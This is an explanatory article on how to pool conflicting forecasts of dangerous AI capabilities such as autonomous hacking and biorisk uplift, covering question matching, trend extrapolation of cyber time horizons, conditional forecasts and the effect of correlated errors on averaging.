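# Combining Conflicting Forecasts of Dangerous AI Capabilities from Different Model Families

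## What is forecast, who forecasts it, and why the numbers differ

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are estimates of when AI systems will gain abilities that could cause severe harm if people misused the systems or lost control of them. Examples include finding and exploiting software flaws unaided and helping a non-expert build a biological weapon. The estimates come from language models, statistical trends and panels of people, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more. Economists and meteorologists have for decades pooled forecasts, which means combining several into one, often with a plain average. But most of what they forecast is measured within months. Forecasts about dangerous AI look further ahead, and two of them are often about different events.

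*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that runs expert panels and forecasting tests, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It compares this with the estimates of a panel of experts, who gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. At face value, Amodei's figure is more than twelve times the experts' figure for 2050.

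Amodei's original remark was much looser than that. Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025) that when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI ends in disaster, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He didn't mention extinction or give a date. Since his two figures add up to 100%, "badly" must include every future that isn't very good. Other public estimates have the same weakness. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures from about 10% to 99.99% and notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

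The experts, by contrast, answered a written question with a threshold and a deadline. They belong to the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute surveys in waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the catastrophe they were asked about in May and June 2026 as one that AI directly causes and that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. The same survey also asked about a far smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the experts' median probability for that by 2050 was 62%. This is 31 times their median for the larger catastrophe by the same deadline, because the threshold is lower.

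| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | The future of AI goes "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Expert panel (median) | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050 | 0.3%; 2% |
| Expert panel (median) | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Four language models (median) | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2030; 2050 | 0.47%; 6% |

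*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, used an intermediate threshold for catastrophe, something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A reader who saw only the word "catastrophe" would think these experts contradicted the panel that answered 0.3%.

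Wording explains only part of the disagreement. The language models and the expert panel answered nearly the same question about 2050, and their forecasts still differ by a factor of three. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about the danger. For the same AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group gave 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%. Pooling is suited to disagreements like these because the forecasters are answering the same question, or nearly so, whereas an average of answers to different questions does not estimate anything.

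### Capability forecasts and risk forecasts

All the figures above are risk forecasts, which give the probability that some harm will happen by a date. A capability forecast gives the probability that an AI system will be able to do a particular thing by a date, whether or not anyone comes to harm. The harm depends on more than the capability. For cyberattacks, it also depends on how many attackers use the system, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much each success costs the victim.

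*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* contains both kinds of forecast. It surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models had several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% if developers also adopted safeguards and the law required screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

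With those numbers, a disagreement about capability can look like one about risk. If the yearly risk is 0.3% without the new abilities and 1.5% with them, a forecaster who thinks it 10% likely that models have the abilities arrives at 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.42%. One who thinks it 90% likely arrives at 1.38%. Their risk forecasts differ more than threefold, even though they agree on how dangerous a capable model would be. With the safeguards in place, the second forecaster's figure drops to about 0.39% and the gap almost closes.

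The study also tested the virology forecast. The median respondent had expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but the researchers then found that models had already done so. Running a test can often settle a capability forecast, but a forecast of a catastrophe by 2050 cannot be checked that way for decades. This is a good reason to forecast the capability separately, even when the harm is what ultimately matters.

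### Language models, trend models and expert panels

A language model makes a forecast much as a human analyst does, by reading about the question and reasoning towards a probability. The stronger systems add several steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from the company Cassi AI that breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information, filters out what is stale or irrelevant and has several models make forecasts. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. Such a system can answer hundreds of questions in a day, and its owner can run it again whenever the news changes.

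Trend models are statistical models that forecast AI capability only by extending past measurements into the future. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has a suite of hacking tasks and an estimate of how long each would take a human expert. From each model's successes and failures, AISI calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. It then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there requires a thirtyfold increase, or 4.9 doublings. That would take 39 months at AISI's November 2025 estimate of one doubling every 8 months, or 23 months at its February 2026 estimate of one every 4.7 months. The next two models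 that AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both curves, and Mythos Preview completed every task in the suite that takes an expert eight hours or more.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on where the curve begins. Lyptus Research applied a similar method to hacking tasks and obtained a doubling time of 9.8 months for the period since 2019 and 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Other trend models track general ability instead of one skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges the results of many standard tests into a single scale, on which the best models gain 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Three more years at that pace would add 1.65 units. According to the paper, extending the trend this way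 ignores its causes, so it cannot anticipate a slowdown, or a speed-up once AI systems contribute to AI research. AISI says its own curve does not show when models will cross a given threshold of danger, or how they would perform against defended, real-world systems.

Expert panels can reason about attackers, defences and politics, for which no series of measurements exists. Some panels ask each member once and report the median. Others use the Delphi method, in which members see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Many panels include both specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Panels are slow and expensive, and few people know both AI development and a field such as virology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants gave these as reasons to test whether language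 models could stand in for human experts, though some doubted the method because it had so little validation.

### Error, Brier score and calibration

The error of a forecast is the difference between the forecast and what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose two forecasters each estimate the probability that an AI model will pass each of five hacking tests by December, and it passes four. Forecaster A said 80% every time, so A's errors are −0.2 on four questions and +0.8 on the fifth. The Brier score squares the errors and averages them: (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. Forecaster B said 95% for the four tests the model passed and 30% for the one it failed, which gives (4 × 0.0025 + 0.09) / 5 = 0.02. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. *How well can large language models predict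 the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model in its sample in October 2025.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated on these five questions, since the events that A called 80% likely happened 80% of the time. B is slightly off, because everything that B called 95% likely came true. B is still much the more useful of the two, having told the tests apart where A did not. (Five questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration in earnest.)

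For rare events, these scores provide little evidence about which forecaster is better. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 0.3% gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and a forecast of 25% gets 0.0625. The lower forecast scores better on this single outcome, but the forecaster who said 25% also thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

On ordinary questions about politics, business and the economy, the best AI systems now score about as well as the best people. In September 2026, they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and machines, according to the Hindustan Times. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute had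 reported a similar tie between AI systems and superforecasters in July, but Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024. Wilson's comparison avoids this problem because the professionals and the bots competed in the same season.

It is less clear how well this skill carries over to forecasting dangerous capabilities. The Metaculus Cup looks only four months ahead, and according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, forecasting benchmarks have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. In a November 2026 overview, Astral Codex Ten described the skill as unproven on long-range questions, conditional questions, and questions about AI progress, which both people and machines have tended to underestimate.

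### Why pooling helps, and what a family is

Pooling works because independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose AI systems will cross some threshold in hacking ability 24 months from now, and three forecasters predict 18, 21 and 33 months. Their errors are −6, −3 and +9 months, so the average forecast is 24 months. Real errors rarely cancel completely, but the average of independent forecasts is usually closer to the truth than a typical individual forecast.

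Now suppose that all three relied on the same out-of-date trend, which added 12 months to each forecast. Their forecasts are then 30, 33 and 45 months, and the average is 36, a year too late. Adding ten more forecasters who used that trend would not remove the extra year. A reader couldn't detect the error from the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts either, because it is 15 months in both cases.

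Language models share many of their forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. The three models come from different companies, yet a pool of all three would hold much less independent information than its size suggests.

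For this reason it matters which forecasters count as one family. In work on language models, "family" usually means the models of one developer, or some narrower line of them. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO dashboard, which publishes the language-model figures in the table above, keeps "one model per family" but began with two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. In statistics, the word means models of one mathematical type, such as all those that fit an exponential curve. For pooling, the useful definition is a group of forecasters that share what is most likely to make them err together, which covers both uses. One developer's language models qualify because they tend to share training data, architectures and ways of failing, according to *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026). Trend models qualify when they extend the same measurements by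 the same method.

A developer's name is only a rough guide to which models belong to the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models and found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, were more likely to make the same mistakes. But accurate models from different companies also made similar mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Many of the best forecasting systems now query several companies' models, so they belong partly to several families. Different kinds of forecaster can also share errors, because a language model that searches the web may find an expert panel's published estimate, or AISI's doubling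 time, and carry any error in it into its own forecast.

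## Putting the forecasts on the same question

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of human labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use, it was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that even within one definition, changing how the question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. It also reports that people with the same training and the same data still reach very different conclusions. Matching the questions removes the disagreement that comes from definitions and framing, so that pooling only has to deal with the genuine disagreement that remains.

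### What has to match

Suppose two people forecast whether AI will be able to break into a well-defended company network by the end of 2026, and one says 90% and the other 20%. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that in every completed run, two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists test conditions that a sceptic could fairly object to. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, one important Windows defence was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Both forecasters could therefore have been right about the network they had in mind. Their forecasts can be pooled only if they refer to the same test and the same pass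 mark.

The capability itself also needs a precise description. "Hacking ability" covers both finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear because companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. Some of the public disagreement about this model was only apparent, because people were describing different versions. Sceptics said it was no better than GPT-5.5, which was true of an early version that some testers had used, but the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger.

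A forecast with a deadline must specify the event and which models count. A developer may have a model for months before releasing it, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, reach the same capability later still. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best hacking models released four months before it. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reports that Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months. Forecasters who agree about progress can therefore give dates about half a year apart if one is forecasting "any model" and the other "any model the public can download".

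Computing allowances can shift the date even more. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes while it works. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, The Decoder reports. The difference is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's recent pace. Results also depend on any help the model gets, from a person or from software that supplies tools and prompts, and on the state of its safeguards, which AISI switched off for its December test.

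The last check is whether a forecast is conditional, meaning it gives the probability of an event assuming something else happens. Conditional forecasts need a separate step, described below.

A question that specifies all of this might read: "Will any AI model released by 31 December 2027, open or closed, succeed at least 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with safeguards off, no human help and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt?" An analyst can ask a language model this question directly and can often convert a trend to fit it, but can rarely survey an expert panel again. If a pool will include a panel's published forecast, it is therefore usually best to use the panel's wording and convert the other forecasts to match. A forecast that nobody can convert without guesswork should stay out of the pool.

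### How trend models produce a forecast

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of forecasting the best AI model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. The direct methods fit an S-shaped curve from that input to the score, because a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The other methods first fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the score. The measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks.

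To backtest the methods, the researchers sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss. An error of 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
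|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The release date with PC-1 did best in the tests. The researchers used the runner-up, the release date with Elo, for their actual forecasts because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. The ranking is weak evidence about which method is best for long forecasts, since some test periods lasted only two months.

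One of those forecasts concerned Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of their data, refitted the curves to each and noted when each fit reached a score of 90%. This technique, called bootstrapping, produces probabilities directly. If 2,000 of the 10,000 fits reach 90% by a certain date, the forecast probability of reaching that score by then is 20%. Their central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model, essentially saturated Cybench, which puts the outcome at the very start of the interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

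These forecasts also depend heavily on the software built around the model. On SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the same Claude model scored about 33% with the researchers' simple software and 62.2% with the best public software. The forecast date for reaching 90% was January 2028 with the simple software and March 2026 with the best.

A single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is

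score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. GPT-5 comes out at 2.65. Take an imaginary hacking benchmark with a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 2. GPT-5 would score 25% on it. At the trend of 0.55 units a year, the best model would score 50% a year later and 75% after two years. The trend's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, so the score after one year could be anywhere from 45% to 56% from this source of uncertainty alone.

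The scale describes each model with one number, and the paper shows where this fails. Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on a benchmark that uses images. A forecast of hacking ability based on general ability could be wrong for the same reason. For its study of Mythos, Epoch AI therefore built a separate scale from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks.

### From a trend to a probability

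The hacking trends from AISI and Lyptus Research can't be compared directly because AISI's horizons are for 80% success and Lyptus's are for 50%. AISI's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was 16 minutes. Lyptus's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 3.2 hours, twelve times as long. The token caps are close, at 2.5 million and 2 million.

If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, Lyptus's 3.2 hours becomes 38 minutes on AISI's 80% measure. AISI's 16 minutes becomes about 30 minutes after four months of growth at its February 2026 estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months. Together, these adjustments remove most of the twelvefold difference between the two figures.

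The next step is to count the doublings still needed, n = log₂(H/h), where h is the current horizon and H is the threshold. The trend crosses the threshold after n × d months, where d is the doubling time. AISI's trend reaches an eight-hour threshold after the 4.9 doublings and 23 months given earlier, in August 2027.

This is a single date, and calculating a probability requires a range of doubling times. AISI reports that leaving out any one model keeps its estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range is too narrow to use, because AISI's estimate was 8 months as recently as November 2025. A more realistic choice is a bell curve on the natural logarithm of the doubling time, centred on 4.7 months, with a standard deviation of 0.3. This puts 95% of the probability between 2.6 and 8.5 months, a range that includes the November estimate. The same spread around Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months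 gives a range of 3.2 to 10.3 months, which includes Lyptus's longer-run estimate of 9.8.

The end of 2027 is 27 months after the end of September 2025. For the trend to cross eight hours by then, 4.9 doublings must fit into that period, so the doubling time must be 5.5 months or less. On the bell curve, 5.5 months is 0.53 standard deviations above the centre, so the probability of a doubling time that short is 70%. The table gives the results for both trends, as an analyst could have calculated them in February 2026.

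| Trend | Starting horizon | Doublings to eight hours | Central crossing date | Probability by end of 2026 | Probability by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 80% success | 16 minutes | 4.9 | August 2027 | 8% | 70% |
| Lyptus as published, 50% success | 3.2 hours | 1.3 | September 2026 | 89% | Over 99% |
| Lyptus converted to 80% success | 38 minutes | 3.6 | October 2027 | 2% | 62% |

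Before the conversion, the two trends appear to disagree sharply about 2026, putting the chance of a crossing at 8% and 89%. After it, both make a crossing in 2026 unlikely, and they nearly agree about 2027. The plain average for the end of 2027 is 66%. It would have been 85% without accounting for the difference in success rates.

The weak point is the assumed ratio of one fifth. If the true ratio is one tenth, Lyptus's trend needs another doubling and its probability for the end of 2027 falls from 62% to 31%. Lyptus has published its data, so an analyst could calculate the 80% horizon instead of assuming it.

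The tests add further uncertainty. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few of those have measured human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which applies the same method to software tasks, had measured times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and found that its trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. An earlier hacking study, Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), shows how large such effects might be. It estimated that the best models of June 2025 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans six minutes, and that this task length was doubling every five months. Extending that trend to February 2026 gives 18 minutes, a tenth of what Lyptus measured. Part of the gap may be faster progress, but the tasks and the estimates of human time also changed, so nobody can tell how much of the gap was forecasting error.

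Mythos Preview, the model that completed all of AISI's eight-hour tasks, dates from April 2026, sixteen months before the central date from AISI's trend. The bell curve above gave a crossing that early a chance of less than 1 in 100,000. The chance was that low because the bell curve covered only uncertainty about the doubling time and assumed that every new model would land exactly on the trend. If models instead arrive ahead of the trend or behind it, with a standard deviation of six months, AISI's trend gives a 16% chance of a crossing by the end of 2026 instead of 8%, and 65% by the end of 2027 instead of 70%. Six months is a reasonable figure in hindsight, since Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of its trend and GPT-5.5 three months ahead. Whether forecasters should expect more early arrivals than late ones is a separate question.

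### Combining conditional forecasts

In the ninth wave of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow, so that AI is still only a capable assistant, and 1% if it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Now take two forecasters who accept both figures and, to keep the sum short, consider only these two scenarios. One thinks rapid progress 10% likely and the other 60%. Their total probabilities are

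0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.08% = 0.172%

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 0.08% = 0.632%.

The second total is nearly four times the first. As in the biorisk example, the two forecasters agree about the danger and differ only about AI progress.

The sum works for any number of scenarios, as long as they exclude one another and cover every possibility. The institute's scenarios for 2030, as Clark describes them, also include moderate progress, in which AI does major research and completes tasks that take several days. The summary of the ninth wave gives no risk figure for that scenario. Suppose both forecasters put the risk there at 0.3%. If the first gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the second gives them 15%, 35% and 50%, their total risks are 0.24% and 0.62%. A weighted average of probabilities is the correct way to combine the scenarios because only one of them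 can come true. The analyst may still use a different rule to pool the forecasters' totals.

The scenario probabilities matter more for some forecasts than for others. The same experts expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Expected losses are then about $48 billion if rapid progress has a 10% chance and about $60 billion, only a quarter more, if it has a 60% chance.

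Analysts should do the sum separately for each forecaster before pooling. Survey reports usually publish only medians, and combining the median of each input does not generally give the median of the forecasters' totals. For example, three experts might give rapid progress a probability of 10%, 30% and 50%. They put the risk under slow progress at 0.05%, 0.08% and 0.1%, and under rapid progress at 1%, 0.5% and 6%. Their totals are 0.15%, 0.21% and 3.05%, with a median of 0.21%, but the sum done with the median of each input gives 0.36%. An analyst with only the published medians can still calculate a rough total, but it may not match what the panel would have said if asked directly.

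*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* used a capability as its condition. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if language models matched the virologists. The overall figure already includes some chance that models would match them. An expert who gave both figures and thought this 10% likely must have put the risk without it at about 0.17%, because 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% = 0.3%. Such an expert could not have thought it more than 20% likely, since 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. The same check can be applied to any forecaster who gives both a conditional and an overall figure.

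OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, that made their overall figure of 0.3% out of date and the 1.5% a better guide to their views. Pooling the old 0.3% with a forecast made after the result was known would be a mistake. The experts might not give 1.5% now, either, because some might decide that the test was easier than they had thought and that passing it means less. The study also found that models had probably reached another of its thirteen capabilities, strong answers to long questions about biological threats. An analyst shouldn't add together the increases in risk for the two capabilities, because a model that has one probably has the other, and each conditional forecast already reflects that.

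An analyst can use the full range of benchmark scores instead of dividing capability into a few scenarios. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), human experts and language models playing experts estimated how a given score on Cybench or on another hacking benchmark, BountyBench, would change the factors that determine the harm from cyberattacks. The paper combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each estimate and calculates the result. An analyst could add a trend model to the start of such a simulation, so that each run first draws a benchmark score for the year in question and then the risk at that score. The average over all the runs would be the total risk.

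## What correlated errors do to an average

The two hacking trends gave a 70% and a 62% chance of reaching eight hours by the end of 2027, for a plain average of 66%. How much an average like this improves on the individual forecasts depends on how accurate they are and how much they disagree. For squared errors, this relationship is exact.

### The squared error of an average

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the relationship for groups of neural networks and noted that it holds for any other kind of method. Call the forecasts x₁ to xₙ, their average x̄ and the outcome y. Each forecaster's error splits into two parts:

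xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − y).

Now square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term, 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − y), averages to zero, because the distances of the forecasts from their own average always add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(x̄ − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

The pool's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts around the pool. Krogh and Vedelsby call this spread "ambiguity".

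The earlier forecasts were 18, 21 and 33 months, and the true figure was 24. Their squared errors were 36, 9 and 81, which average 42. Subtracting the spread, which was also 42, gives the pool a squared error of zero. When all three relied on the out-of-date trend that added a year to each forecast, their squared errors were 36, 81 and 441, which average 186. The spread was still 42, so the pool's squared error was 144, which corresponds to an error of twelve months.

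*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the identity also holds for probabilities, with an outcome of 0 or 1. Claude Mythos Preview crossed the eight-hour threshold in April 2026, so the outcome for the two hacking trends was 1. Their squared errors were 0.09 and 0.1444, an average of 0.1172. Subtracting the spread of 0.0016 gives the pool's squared error, 0.1156. Because the trends agreed so closely, the pool's squared error was only about 1% lower than their average.

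Since the spread cannot be negative, the squared error of a plain average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The two are equal only when all the forecasts are the same. In that case a million networks contain no more information than one, as Krogh and Vedelsby remark. But the pool can easily do worse than its best member. In the example with the out-of-date trend, the forecaster who said 30 months was off by six months and the pool by twelve.

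More disagreement among forecasters is useful only if their average error doesn't also rise. Suppose a fourth forecaster joins the original three and predicts 60 months. The spread rises from 42 to 274.5, but the forecasters' average squared error rises from 42 to 355.5, and the pooled forecast, which had been exactly right, is now nine months too late.

An analyst can calculate the spread before anyone knows the outcome. The members' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread, because the pool's squared error cannot be negative. Three forecasts with a spread of 42 must therefore have a root-mean-square error of at least 6.5 months. The spread does not set an upper limit on the error. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that low disagreement does not imply low error, and that a strongly biased group will tend to agree.

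### Bracketing

Two forecasts bracket the outcome when one is too high and the other too low. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, which introduced the term, explains that the average of two such forecasts must have a smaller error than the forecasts have on average, even when error is measured as distance from the truth instead of squared distance. If the true figure is 24 months, forecasts of 18 and 33 miss by 6 and 9 months, or 7.5 on average, while their average of 25.5 misses by 1.5. Forecasts of 30 and 45 don't bracket the truth, so their average misses by 13.5 months, the mean of their individual errors of 6 and 21. In the paper's experiments, people commonly thought that an average of two judges' estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge.

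Correlated errors make bracketing rarer. If the errors of two unbiased forecasters follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the forecasters bracket the outcome with probability arccos(r)/π. This probability is 50% when their errors are independent and 20% when r is 0.8.

On a yes-or-no question, the outcome is either 0 or 1 and every forecast lies between them, so two forecasts can never bracket the outcome. The absolute error of an average forecast therefore equals the average of its members' absolute errors. Averaging does better on the Brier score because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so reducing the worst forecast's error helps more than diluting the best forecast hurts. Two forecasters can still bracket the right probability, for example with forecasts of 25% and 35% for events that happen 30% of the time.

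### Equally good forecasters

The identity describes a pool after the outcome is known. To judge a pool in advance, an analyst must estimate its likely error, which depends on the error correlation. Suppose that n forecasters are unbiased, that each has an error variance of s² (the average squared error over many questions), and that every pair has the same error correlation, r.

It helps to picture each error as the sum of two parts. One part, with variance rs², is the same for every forecaster. The other, with variance (1 − r)s², is private to each. Averaging leaves the shared part as it was, but the private parts are independent and partly cancel, so that averaging n of them divides their variance by n. The variance of the pool's error is therefore

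s²(r + (1 − r)/n), or equivalently s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r).

If the errors were independent, the variance would be s²/n. The effective number is the number of independent forecasters that would give the same variance as the actual pool:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is r = 0.8, three forecasters are equivalent to 3/2.6 = 1.15 independent ones. The error variance of their average is 0.87s², so its typical error is only 7% smaller than one forecaster's. As n grows, the effective number of independent forecasters approaches 1/r, so with this correlation it can't exceed 1.25 however many forecasters are added.

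| Forecasters in the pool | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.27 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.70 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. They called the upper limits on precision "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu restate the formula in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009) and attribute the dependence to experts often seeing the same data, having similar training and using similar methods.

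The r in these formulas is the correlation between errors, which can be very different from the correlation between forecasts. Two excellent weather forecasters will predict almost the same temperatures all year because both are nearly right, but their small errors may be independent.

Economic forecasts fit the formula well. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has averaged 38 participants per quarter since 1968. They drew thousands of random groups of each size from 1 to 20 and calculated the average squared error of each group's mean forecast. As groups grew, this error levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation. In the formula, that share approaches r, so the error correlations must be about 0.8 and 0.6. Almost all the gain came from the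 first five forecasters. With r = 0.8, the formula gives 84% of a single forecaster's squared error for five forecasters and 81% for twenty.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.1 to 0.3 given earlier as typical for human forecasters. Some of the difference may be due to events that hardly anyone could have predicted. Diebold and colleagues note that recessions tend to surprise forecasters, and when one begins, nearly all the growth forecasts are too high.

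On yes-or-no questions, two forecasters' errors can be perfectly correlated even when they misjudge the probability in opposite directions. Suppose that events of some kind happen 30% of the time, and the forecasters always predict 25% and 35%. Their errors are −0.75 and −0.65 when an event happens and +0.25 and +0.35 when it doesn't, so the correlation is 1. Their average is exactly right, but averaging lowers the expected Brier score only from 0.2125 to 0.21, because the remaining 0.21 comes from chance, which no forecaster could remove. A low effective number can therefore mean that the forecasters repeat one another's mistakes, or that there was little error for averaging to remove.

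A better way of combining the forecasts would not remove the limit either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* considers language models that answer true-or-false questions, where all the models are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. (The correlation is between normally distributed variables that determine whether each model errs, not between the errors themselves.) The paper proves that even the best possible rule for combining the answers of infinitely many such models gets some questions wrong. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.8, combining them lowers the share of wrong answers from 20% to 17%. With a correlation of 0.3, the share falls to 6%.

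Correlation also changes what an analyst should infer from the spread. Subtracting the pool's expected squared error from a single forecaster's gives the expected spread,

s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/n).

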